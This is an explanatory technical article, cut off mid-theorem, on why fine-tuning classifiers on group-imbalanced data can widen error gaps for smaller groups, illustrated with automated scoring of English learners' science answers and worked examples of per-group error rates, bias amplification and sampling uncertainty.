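# Why training a classifier on imbalanced data can widen error gaps for smaller groups

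## Fine-tuning, groups and error rates

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment. Developers often build one by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large general dataset and training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. In this further training, developers usually aim to minimize the average error over the examples. When most of the examples come from one group of people, the classifier can become more accurate overall but less accurate for a smaller group.

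Automated scoring of school science tests is one example. A pupil writes a few sentences explaining a phenomenon, and a model scores the answer 0, 1 or 2. The model learned from answers that human raters had scored, and few of those answers came from English learners, who are still learning the language of the test. According to the National Center for Education Statistics' *English Learners in Public Schools* (2024), English learners made up 10.6% of US public school pupils in fall 2021. An English learner may understand the science but explain it in words that rarely appear in the training answers. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners* (2025), researchers fine-tuned scoring models on different mixes of answers from English learners and other pupils to find out how much the mix matters.

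Machine scoring of this sort is already routine. The California Department of Education, in its technical report on the state's 2024–25 science test, lists 25 written-answer questions that counted toward pupils' results, and software scored all 25. The test contractor had built each scoring model from a random sample of roughly 1,800 to 2,500 human-scored answers. If English learners appeared in a sample of 1,800 at their national rate, they would supply about 190 answers. (California's engine is of an older type than the models below: it extracts linguistic features from an answer and feeds them to a regression or a similar statistical model. But it too learns from a human-scored sample, so the arithmetic of group sizes applies to it just as well.)

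### What a classifier computes

A neural classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the input into a representation, a list of numbers. A last layer then turns those numbers into one raw score per label, and a function called softmax converts the raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

For a science answer, the classifier might output probabilities of 0.1 for zero points, 0.3 for one point and 0.6 for two. It then assigns the most probable label, two points. The decision boundary consists of the representations for which two labels are tied as most probable.

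BERT, a Google language model used in many fine-tuning studies, illustrates the two stages. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first pre-trained the model on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, blanked out most of them and trained the network to restore them. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another. Neither task needs human labels. To make a classifier, they added a last layer with one row of 768 weights per label, because the smaller version of BERT represents a text as 768 numbers. A scorer with three possible marks therefore has 2,304 new weights, in addition to the 110 million already set by pre-training. Fine-tuning took three passes over the labelled data for the standard language tasks they tried, one of which had only 2,500 training examples. Almost all of the scorer's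 weights therefore start from values learned on text that nobody selected with science answers or English learners in mind.

### Full fine-tuning, last-layer training and LoRA

Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the pre-trained network they are free to change.

Full fine-tuning, which Devlin and colleagues used, updates every weight, so the representation itself can change. A distinction that the pre-trained model represented only weakly can become much stronger if it helps predict the labels.

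Last-layer training fits only the final layer's weights and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the network's representation as its input. For the BERT scorer, it would adjust only 2,304 numbers. It can change how much weight a feature gets, but it cannot add a feature that the representation lacks.

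Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies in between. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn a correction to it, which they force into the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 768 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 768, which makes 12,288 trainable weights, about 2% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the pre-trained model. On RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million weights with LoRA and averaged 87.2 over eight language tasks, while full fine-tuning trained 125 million and averaged 86.4. They applied the correction only to the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the method as placing the correction in every linear layer. Raising the rank brings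 LoRA closer to full fine-tuning.

An average score over tasks does not show whether the choice of method matters for smaller groups, and two papers from 2024 reach different conclusions. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports that lower ranks widened the gap between majority and minority groups in classification, with lower accuracy for the under-represented groups. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two image models and two language models. They found individual cases where LoRA worsened results for a subgroup, but no consistent pattern, and in many cases LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. Developers typically use the small ranks that *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* warns about, so the disagreement concerns ordinary LoRA settings. Together, the two papers do not support a general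 rule that LoRA is unfair to small groups, but a study that fine-tunes with LoRA should at least state its rank.

### The average loss

All these methods minimise a loss. For a single example, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The average loss is the mean over all training examples, weighted equally, and minimising it is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

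Nothing in that definition mentions groups, yet group sizes are in it. Suppose the $n$ training examples consist of $n_A$ from group A and $n_B$ from group B, and write $\ell_i$ for the cost of example $i$. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the sum into a majority part and a minority part, both still divided by $n$. Multiplying and dividing each part by its own group's size then brings out the shares:

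$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell_i = \frac{n_A}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\ell_i\right) + \frac{n_B}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\ell_i\right) = s_A L_A + s_B L_B$$

The average loss is the sum of the groups' average losses, $L_A$ and $L_B$, weighted by their shares of the data, $s_A$ and $s_B$.

Suppose group A supplies 95% of the examples and has a loss of 0.20, while group B supplies 5% and has a loss of 0.80. The average loss, weighted by group size, is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.230. If a change to the classifier lowers A's loss to 0.18 and raises B's to 1.10, the average falls to 0.226, so the change is an improvement by the measure that training minimises. If the groups were the same size, the same change would raise the average from 0.50 to 0.64.

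The example assumes a trade-off between the two groups' losses, which may not exist. If a single setting of the weights makes both $L_A$ and $L_B$ as low as they can go, it also minimises $s_A L_A + s_B L_B$ for any positive shares, so a 95-to-5 split would do no harm through this mechanism. Much of the dispute over imbalance is about how often such a setting exists for fine-tuned models, and what happens when training stops before reaching it.

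### Group imbalance, class imbalance and cells

Two kinds of lopsidedness are easy to confuse. Group imbalance means that one group supplies many more training examples than another. Class imbalance means that one label is much more common than another, whoever the examples come from. A dataset can have either without the other, and a table of cells, one for each combination of group and label, shows which it has. Take 1,000 scored answers, with the marks reduced to high and low:

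| | High-scoring | Low-scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other pupils | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| English learners | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

The groups are split nine to one, but the labels are nearly even at 460 to 540, so a developer who checked only the label counts would see nothing wrong. The classifier has just ten examples of a good explanation by an English learner. Within that group, low marks outnumber high ones nine to one, so a classifier that picks up signs of learner English can use them as evidence for a low mark. With 500 pupils in each group and 50 high-scoring answers in each, the data would have severe class imbalance but no group imbalance.

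The same layout describes Waterbirds, a benchmark of composite images in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is a distraction. In the training set that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, the two cells where bird and background match hold 3,498 and 1,057 images. The two where they clash hold 184 and 56. For most of the images the background predicts the label, and in the small cells it points the wrong way, which makes it a spurious correlation. (Kirichenko and colleagues call each of these combinations a "group". "Cell" is the safer word where groups of people are also under discussion, because 100 English learners and ten high-scoring English learners are very different amounts of data.)

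### Error rates for each group

Like the loss, a classifier's overall accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, is an average across groups weighted by their size. A classifier could therefore mislabel every member of a group that makes up 5% of the test set and still have an overall accuracy of 95%.

As a less extreme case, suppose a scorer marks 1,000 new answers, 50 of them by English learners, and human raters have determined the correct score for each answer.

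| | Deserves high, gets high | Deserves high, gets low | Deserves low, gets high | Deserves low, gets low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other pupils (950) | 460 | 15 | 15 | 460 |
| English learners (50) | 4 | 16 | 4 | 26 |

The scorer is right on 950 answers out of 1,000, an accuracy of 95%. Among English learners it is right on 4 + 26 = 30 out of 50, or 60%. Counting a high mark as the positive label, the false-positive rate is the share of low-deserving answers that nevertheless get a high mark, and the false-negative rate is the share of high-deserving answers that get a low one:

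| | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other pupils | 920/950 = 96.8% | 15/475 = 3.2% | 15/475 = 3.2% |
| English learners | 30/50 = 60.0% | 4/30 = 13.3% | 16/20 = 80.0% |
| Everyone | 950/1,000 = 95.0% | 19/505 = 3.8% | 31/495 = 6.3% |

The error gap, the difference in the share of answers misclassified, is 40.0 minus 3.2, or about 37 percentage points. The true-positive gap is larger, at about 77 points, because the scorer finds 96.8% of the good answers by other pupils and 20% of those by English learners. The scorer's 60% accuracy on English learners' answers overstates its ability, since a rule that gave every English learner a low mark would also be right on 30 answers out of 50.

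Which of these numbers to watch depends on the harm. Failing to give a pupil a high mark they deserved counts toward the false-negative rate. In toxicity detection, where the positive label is "toxic", removing a harmless comment counts toward the false-positive rate. Overall agreement doesn't show either rate. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, found that eleven scorers agreed with an expert on 67% to 78% of physics answers, but all tended to under-score the linguistically weaker ones, significantly so in five cases.

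For this reason WestEd, a US education research organisation, advises testers to break down scoring accuracy by student group and to sample enough members of each group for reliable statistics. Sample size matters as much as the breakdown. With 50 English learners, an observed accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the false-negative rate above is based on only 20 answers.

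California runs checks by student group using the standardised mean difference, which compares the average machine score with the average human score. This would catch the scorer in the table, which gives English learners 8 high marks instead of the 20 they deserve. It would miss a scorer that wrongly failed ten English learners and wrongly passed another ten, because the averages would match even though accuracy was still 60%.

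### Compared with what?

A 37-point gap shows that a scorer serves one group badly, but it does not prove that skewed training data caused the gap. Feser and Tschisgale tested eleven scorers, two of which were general-purpose OpenAI models that they gave written instructions but did not train on scored answers. An imbalance in such answers therefore cannot explain those two models' bias. Balancing the training data does not reliably close a gap either. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), an image classifier trained on balanced data still did worse on photographs of faces annotated as Black than would be expected from training on that group alone.

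Claiming that skewed data widened a gap therefore means comparing the existing classifier with an alternative. The alternative could be a classifier trained on the same number of examples in equal proportions, one trained only on the smaller group, or the pre-trained model before any fine-tuning. These comparisons can give different results for the same scorer. A separate measure, bias amplification, compares the model's predictions with the labels in its training data instead. So the question is when training on skewed data widens an error gap, compared with which alternative, and by what mechanism.

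## How to tell whether training has widened a gap

Researchers can use four comparisons to test whether training widened a gap. One compares the classifier's predictions with the labels in its training data. The other three compare its error gap with that of another model: the same model before fine-tuning, a model fine-tuned on balanced data of the same total size, or a model fine-tuned on the original data plus extra examples from the smaller group.

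### Measures of the gap

In this section, A is the larger group and B is the smaller one. The error gap and the true-positive gap are defined as before, and a positive value of either means the classifier performs worse on B. Researchers call a true-positive gap of zero "equal opportunity".

Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. For the scorer described earlier, which marked 1,000 answers with 95% accuracy, it is 60% if the groups are English learners and other pupils. If each combination of group and deserved mark counts as a separate group, it drops to 20%, because the scorer found only 4 of the 20 good answers by English learners. The error gap can also change while worst-group accuracy stays the same. If accuracy for the other pupils fell from 97% to 70%, the gap would shrink from 37 points to 10, but worst-group accuracy would still be 60%.

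None of these measures distinguishes one kind of mistake from another. Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes*, describe two occupation classifiers that are equally accurate on doctors. One makes similar errors for both sexes, while the other mislabels female doctors as nurses and male doctors as surgeons. The same problem arises with a scorer that gives marks of 0, 1 or 2, because scoring a 2 as a 1 counts as one error, and so does scoring it as a 0.

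### Comparing with another model

Comparing a model's results with and without fine-tuning shows how the gap changed. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model to predict which of four housing levels a homeless person would reach. Without fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 23.2%, and its true-positive disparity, the average distance between a group's true-positive rate and the overall rate, was 0.012. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 70.2% and the disparity to 0.071. The data included about four men for every woman, and Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplified disparities affecting minority groups.

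The figures do not establish that cause. Random guessing among four levels would be right 25% of the time, so the untuned model was failing nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap. A random forest, an older kind of model with no pre-training, had the same disparity of 0.071 on the same records. When Lee and colleagues added summaries of outreach workers' notes, the fine-tuned model's disparity fell to 0.021, although the ratio of men to women had not changed. The test set also held only 15% of 471 clients, or about 71 people, of whom perhaps 14 were women.

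Comparing the error gap before and after fine-tuning suits models that can attempt the task from written instructions alone. It does not work for a BERT scorer, which has no meaningful gap before fine-tuning because its last layer starts untrained.

A measurement from before fine-tuning, where available, can show that the gap already existed. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases in a pre-trained model can survive fine-tuning on data that does not contain them. But *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), which covers occupation and toxicity classifiers, attributes most of the variation in bias after fine-tuning to the fine-tuning data. Both can be true, since an inherited bias may persist while the new data accounts for most of the differences between fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning also does not always widen gaps. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver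 Bullet* (2026), fine-tuning on data adjusted for fairness gave gaps 42% to 54% smaller, depending on the measure, than prompting with a few examples.

A developer can isolate the effect of a group's share by keeping the size of the training set fixed and changing only the mix. For example, a set of 900 answers from other pupils and 100 from English learners would become 500 of each. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, built 11 equal-sized training sets for each attribute they studied, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They averaged nine runs and found that some groups' accuracy did not change with their share.

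Because the total is fixed, every answer added from English learners replaces one from another pupil. The gap can therefore shrink because the larger group's accuracy fell, which a developer can detect only by measuring each group's accuracy separately. A developer with 100 English-learner answers can build a balanced set of at most 200, and should compare a classifier trained on it with one trained on 200 answers in the original nine-to-one mix. Comparing it with one trained on the full 1,000 would confuse the effect of balance with the effect of less data.

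Adding examples from the smaller group avoids that trade-off and is closer to what a developer would do. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added 20 real high-scoring answers by English learners to small training sets for five science questions. Bias amplification fell on four questions and rose on one. This kind of experiment shows whether more data helps, but not why, because it raises both the group's share of the data and its number of examples. Here, adding only high-scoring answers also changed the mix of labels among English learners.

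### Comparing predictions with labels

A comparison with the training labels needs no second model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced it for models that label both what appears in a photograph and the gender of the person. In their training labels for one collection, imSitu, women made up 66% of the people cooking. In the model's predictions they made up 84%. For an activity or object $o$ and a gender $g$, the measure starts from a share of counts $c$:

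$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Amplification is this share in the predictions minus the share in the training labels, so it is 0.18 for women and cooking. For each activity or object, Zhao and colleagues calculated amplification for the gender with more than half of the training images, then averaged the results. The mean was 0.050 for activities in imSitu and 0.036 for objects in COCO, another photograph collection.

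*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the measure can get the direction wrong. In COCO, men appear in 71% of the images overall but 56% of the images with ovens, so ovens go with women more often than chance would predict. The 2017 rule nevertheless treats ovens as linked to men, because men appear in most of the oven images. The model cut men's share of oven images by ten points, which strengthened the link between ovens and women, but the measure recorded this as negative amplification.

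A second flaw is that the measure doesn't separate errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender. For keyboards, men's share rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions, even though the model predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men, 0.20% of the time against a true 0.32%. The rise came from its gender predictions, since it labelled 78% of the people shown with keyboards as men when 70% were. Wang and Russakovsky then adjusted only the cut-off for predicting "man" so that the overall share of people predicted to be men matched the data. Mean amplification on COCO's test images fell from 0.040 to 0.001 without retraining, so nearly all of it had depended on the cut-off.

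Their directional measure starts from the person's actual group and compares how often the label applies with how often the model predicts it:

$$\Delta_g = P(\hat{T}=1 \mid g) - P(T=1 \mid g)$$

Here $T=1$ means that the label truly applies and $\hat{T}=1$ that the model predicts it. The measure adds $\Delta_g$ for groups that have the label more often than chance, subtracts it for the others, and averages over all pairs of group and label. A negative result means that the model dampened the difference in the labels. (There is a mirror-image version for models that also predict the group, which a science scorer does not do.)

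### The errors behind amplification

For two groups and one label, Wang and colleagues use a simpler version. They subtract B's rate of high marks from A's in the predictions, then subtract the same difference in the human marks. When A has the higher rate in the human marks, the result is $\Delta_A - \Delta_B$, which is twice the value from Wang and Russakovsky's averaging.

This version breaks down into errors. Let $FP_g$ be the share of group $g$ that deserves a low mark and gets a high one, and $FN_g$ the share that deserves a high mark and gets a low one. Both are shares of the whole group, unlike the false-positive and false-negative rates given earlier, which divide by only the low-deserving or high-deserving members. Let $H_g$ be the share that deserves a high mark and gets it. Then:

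$$\text{true rate}_g = H_g + FN_g, \qquad \text{predicted rate}_g = H_g + FP_g$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $\Delta_g = FP_g - FN_g$, the net upward shift in the group's marks. Taking B's shift from A's gives:

$$\text{amplification} = (FP_A - FP_B) + (FN_B - FN_A)$$

For the scorer with 95% accuracy, $FP$ and $FN$ are each 15/950, or 0.016, among the other pupils. Among English learners, $FP$ is 4/50 = 0.08 and $FN$ is 16/50 = 0.32. Amplification is therefore (0.016 − 0.08) + (0.32 − 0.016) = 0.24. Counting high marks gives the same answer. Human raters gave high marks to 50% of the other pupils and 40% of the English learners, while the scorer gave them to 50% and 16%, so the gap grew by 24 points, from 10 to 34.

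When high-scoring English learners are rare, Wang and colleagues expect both brackets to be positive, meaning that the majority gets more undeserved high marks and the minority misses out on more deserved ones. In this example the first bracket is negative, but amplification is still large because the missed high marks outweigh it.

Amplification does not measure the gap in error rates. A group's error rate is $FP_g + FN_g$, but amplification depends only on $FP_g - FN_g$, so errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out. If $FP$ and $FN$ are both 0.02 in A and both 0.10 in B, amplification is zero, although the classifier gets 4% of A and 20% of B wrong. If the classifier's only errors are undeserved high marks for 4% of A and undeserved low marks for 4% of B, the error gap is zero, but amplification is 0.08.

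Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was close to zero at almost every threshold, yet the difference in false-positive rates between two racial groups was large at every realistic threshold. Amplification is also measured against the labels as if they were correct, so a model that copies biased labels perfectly scores zero.

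### Sampling error in small groups

All these measures are estimates from a test set, and those for the smaller group rest on few examples. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on $n$ test examples, an approximate 95% interval extends this far on either side:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points for 50 examples and 1.1 for 5,000. The smaller sample accounts for most of the uncertainty in a gap, so testing 5,000 pupils from group A and 50 from group B still leaves the gap uncertain by about 11 points either way. Narrowing group B's margin of error to 3 points would take roughly 680 examples.

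A change in the gap is even harder to detect. Testing two classifiers on the same answers helps, because only answers that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If there are five such answers among 50 English learners, and the older classifier gets four of them right, the newer one's accuracy is six points lower. That drop could easily be chance, because five tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

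The formula fails when there are very few examples. Wang and colleagues note that science questions with about 200 answers from English learners would typically leave three or fewer high-scoring ones in the test set. If a scorer gets all three right, the formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which the testing toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for accuracy, runs from about 44% to 100%.

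A fixed limit on acceptable gaps doesn't account for group size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be before a difference in favourable decisions can be statistically significant. If 90% of the whole population gets an unfavourable decision, a test can't detect that a group is at a disadvantage unless the group has at least 35 members, even if every member gets an unfavourable decision. Failing to detect a gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness when the group is small. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and in about 95% when it had 120.

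Noise can also make a gap appear between groups whose true accuracy is the same. If ten groups of 50 people each had a true accuracy of 80%, the difference between the highest and lowest observed accuracy would average about 17 points, and the worst group's observed accuracy would average about 71%. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common summaries of disparity, including the difference between the best and worst groups, overstate the true differences because of this noise. The measured variance between groups, for example, exceeds the true variance, on average, by the mean sampling variance of the groups' scores. After they corrected for this on an income dataset, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

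Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can be equally accurate overall but have different gaps. Wang and Russakovsky trained three image models five times each. They could rank the models consistently by average precision, a measure of predictive performance. They couldn't rank them by the false-positive gap or by amplification, because the intervals overlapped too much. Comparing two training mixes therefore requires several runs of each as well as a large test set. Of the 48 fairness papers Wang and Russakovsky surveyed, 25 reported results without error bars.

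### Absolute and relative gaps

Even with exact error rates, two people can disagree about whether a gap has widened. Suppose fine-tuning helps both groups:

| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| After | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 3.0 |

The absolute gap narrowed, but the relative gap widened. The error rate fell by 8 percentage points for group B and 6 for group A, but that was a 40% reduction for B and a 60% reduction for A. This can easily happen in fine-tuning, which usually lowers error rates for every group.

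Whether people see a gap as a difference or a ratio affects how they judge its trend. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 students death rates from fictional diseases in two populations, before and after a health programme. In scenarios where the difference fell and the ratio rose, students who also saw a graph of the ratio judged 70% of the time that inequality had increased, compared with 25% for those who saw a graph of the difference.

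Another problem with ratios is that they depend on whether one counts errors or successes. In the table, A's accuracy is 12.5% higher than B's before fine-tuning (90% against 80%) and 9.1% higher afterwards (96% against 88%), so the relative gap in accuracy narrowed while the relative gap in errors widened. The difference in percentage points is the same size for accuracy and errors. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to measuring inequalities in maternal and child health care, recommends reporting at least one absolute and one relative measure and explaining any conflict between them. For a classifier, the simplest way to do this is to publish each group's error rate and the number of test examples behind it.

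## How minimising average error moves the decision boundary toward the larger group

A gap can widen even when both groups have plenty of examples and training works as intended, if one rule has to serve two groups that need different rules. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of predicting college performance from SAT scores. Suppose majority students hire tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score, while minority students do not. The same score then predicts different college performance in each group. If a classifier that ignores group membership cannot fit both groups, minimising its overall error makes it fit the majority.

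### One cutoff for two groups

A simple example with one feature and invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a scorer reduces each science answer to one number, $x$, which rises with the quality of the explanation but also with the fluency of the wording. For pupils who are not English learners (group A), $x$ is normally distributed with a mean of 1 for good answers and −1 for weak ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. For English learners (group B), less fluent wording lowers $x$ by 1 for every answer, so the means are 0 and −2. Half of the answers in each group are good.

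The scorer gives a high mark to every answer above some cutoff $t$, which is the decision boundary in one dimension. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, the error rates are:

$$E_A(t) = \tfrac12\left[\Phi(t-1) + \Phi(-t-1)\right], \qquad E_B(t) = \tfrac12\left[\Phi(t) + \Phi(-t-2)\right]$$

The first term in each bracket is the share of good answers that get a low mark, and the second is the share of weak answers that get a high mark. The error rate is lowest at a cutoff of 0 for group A and −1 for group B, and is 15.9% in both cases. Because the scorer uses one cutoff for both groups, the best cutoff for average error is the $t$ that minimises $s_A E_A(t) + s_B E_B(t)$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the groups' shares of the data.

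With equal shares, the best cutoff is −0.5, halfway between the two, and both groups have an error rate of 18.8%. As A's share grows, the best cutoff moves toward 0:

| A's share | Best cutoff | Error in A | Error in B | Good answers found in A | Good answers found in B | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| 75% | −0.22 | 16.4% | 22.6% | 89% | 59% | 30 points |
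| 90% | −0.08 | 15.9% | 24.8% | 86% | 53% | 33 points |
| 99% | −0.01 | 15.9% | 26.0% | 84% | 50% | 34 points |

Near −0.5, weak answers outnumber good ones by 2.7 to 1 among other pupils, while good answers outnumber weak ones by the same ratio among English learners. If both groups wrote the same number of answers, an answer at −0.5 would be as likely to be good as weak. When other pupils write 90% of the answers, weak ones outnumber good ones at −0.5 by about 2.2 to 1, so a low mark there is right more often than a high one. The best cutoff therefore moves up to the point where good and weak answers are equally common.

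Real training minimises the average loss rather than the number of errors, but this makes little difference here. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability at each $x$ matches the true share of good answers there, and that share crosses one half at the cutoffs in the table. (Logistic regression can only approximate those shares in this example, so its cutoff may be slightly different.)

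Most of the increase in B's error rate happens while the imbalance is still moderate. Going from equal shares to 75/25 raises the rate by 3.8 points, while going from 90/10 to 99/1 adds only 1.2, because by 90/10 the cutoff is already close to the value that minimises A's error.

### Fine-tuning a balanced model on skewed data

Suppose a developer takes a scorer with a cutoff of −0.5, trained on equal numbers of answers from both groups, and fine-tunes it on data with a 90/10 split. The cutoff rises to −0.08. On 1,000 new answers with the same split, wrong marks for the 900 other pupils fall from about 169 to 143, while wrong marks for the 100 English learners rise from about 19 to 25. Overall accuracy rises from 81.2% to 83.2%, but the gap between the two groups' error rates grows from zero to 8.9 percentage points.

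This can happen without any change to the representation, because raising a cutoff only requires changing one number in the last layer. All three methods described earlier (full fine-tuning, last-layer training and LoRA with a trainable last layer) can change that number.

Training on skewed data moves the cutoff toward the value that minimises average error for that mix, so whether the gap widens also depends on which side of that value the cutoff started. If the first scorer had learned only from other pupils, its cutoff would have been 0 and its error rate for English learners 26.1%. Fine-tuning that scorer on the same 90/10 data would lower the rate to 24.8% and narrow the gap.

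The gain in overall accuracy also depends on the share of pupils who are English learners. In a district where they make up half, moving the cutoff from −0.5 to −0.08 would lower accuracy from 81.2% to 79.6%.

In this example the smaller group's extra errors are all missed good answers, and its weak answers get fewer undeserved high marks, 2.7% instead of 6.7%. If B's numbers were one unit higher than A's instead of one unit lower, the example would be a mirror image, and the extra errors would be false positives. A toxicity classifier could behave like this if harmless comments in a minority dialect contained words that usually signal abuse in the majority's comments. With a 90/10 split, it would flag 47% of the harmless comments in that dialect. The error gap would still be 8.9 points, but the smaller group would have the higher true-positive rate, so a test of equal opportunity alone would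 not show that this group was the one being harmed.

### Equal shares do not mean equal treatment

In the first row of the table, both groups have the same error rate, but the scorer gives high marks to 93% of the good answers by other pupils and only 69% of those by English learners. The cutoff of −0.5 is too low for other pupils, so 31% of their weak answers get high marks and only 7% of their good answers get low ones. It is too high for English learners, so only 7% of their weak answers get high marks and 31% of their good answers get low ones.

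All four cells are the same size in that row, so there is no imbalance left to correct. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, make the general point that balancing makes the cells equally common but leaves the distribution of features within each cell as it was. If the positives in one group tend to fall lower on the feature than the positives in the other, a single cutoff will usually miss more of them. (Separate cutoffs of 0 and −1 would find 84% of the good answers in both groups, but they raise problems of their own, which come up under remedies.)

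About 24 points of the 33-point gap at 90/10, nearly three quarters, therefore come from using one cutoff for two groups that need different ones. The other 9 or so come from the skewed mix, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to group imbalance.

The same compromise arises when there are many features. In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) analysed a model of this kind, in which each group has its own linear rule for the correct label and a single linear classifier is trained on both groups. Their motivating example is drug trials, where women were historically under-represented and a drug may be effective under different conditions in women and men. When they varied the groups' shares of the data, the classifier was more accurate for whichever group was larger. Their equations matched simulations, and a similar experiment on CelebA, a collection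 of celebrity photographs, showed the same pattern.

### How the log-odds change with group share

Ma and colleagues give a formula for the direction and speed of the shift at any point in feature space. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a positive label to that of a negative one. The decision boundary lies where the log-odds are zero, because the probability of a positive label is one half there.

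Let $g_A(x)$ and $g_B(x)$ be the densities of features $x$ in each group, meaning how common such examples are within the group. Let $\eta_A(x)$ and $\eta_B(x)$ be the probabilities that an example with those features is positive if it comes from A or from B. In the pooled data, the densities of positives and negatives at $x$ are:

$$q_1 = s_A\, g_A \eta_A + s_B\, g_B \eta_B, \qquad q_0 = s_A\, g_A (1-\eta_A) + s_B\, g_B (1-\eta_B)$$

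The log-odds are $\log(q_1/q_0)$. Differentiating them with respect to B's share, with $s_A = 1 - s_B$, gives a formula in which most of the terms cancel:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_B}\log\frac{q_1(x)}{q_0(x)} = \frac{g_A(x)\,g_B(x)\,\big(\eta_B(x)-\eta_A(x)\big)}{q_0(x)\,q_1(x)}$$

The densities cannot be negative, so the sign depends only on $\eta_B - \eta_A$. Shrinking B's share lowers the log-odds where an example from B is more likely to be positive than an example from A with the same features, and raises them where it is less likely. Group share has no effect where the two probabilities are equal.

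In the worked example the log-odds are $2x$ for other pupils and $2x + 2$ for English learners, so $\eta_B$ is larger than $\eta_A$ everywhere. At $x = -0.5$, an answer has a 73% chance of being good if an English learner wrote it and a 27% chance otherwise. A scorer that uses only $x$ has to average the two, weighted by each group's share of the answers. Its estimate is 50% when the shares are equal and 32% when other pupils write 90% of the answers. Neither group's answers have changed, but an answer at −0.5 now probably came from a pupil who isn't an English learner, so the lower estimate is correct for a scorer that uses only $x$.

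The formula also implies that underrepresentation should not hurt group B in this way if $\eta_B$ is below $\eta_A$ near the boundary, because adding more of B's data then makes the classifier stricter, and it accepts fewer of B's positives. This can easily happen when positives are rare in B, as in the earlier table of 1,000 training answers, where only 10 of the 100 answers by English learners were high-scoring. At that rate, the log-odds for English learners in the worked example fall from $2x + 2$ to about $2x - 0.2$, slightly below those for other pupils. Collecting more answers from English learners with the same share of high-scoring answers would then raise the best cutoff.

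### The theorem on group size

The formula describes single points. To get from there to a true-positive gap, Ma and colleagues compare the best classifier for the skewed data with the best classifier for data in which the groups have equal shares and are otherwise unchanged. They call the first distribution's larger group A. Under their conditions, the skewed classifier's true-positive gap is wider by at least

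$$C\left(s_A - \tfrac12\right), \qquad C = \frac{\kappa\, c_\Psi\, c'}{\bar\omega_A\,\bar\omega_B}$$

where $\bar\omega_A$ and $\bar\omega_B$ are the groups' shares of all positive examples. The other three constants come from four conditions:

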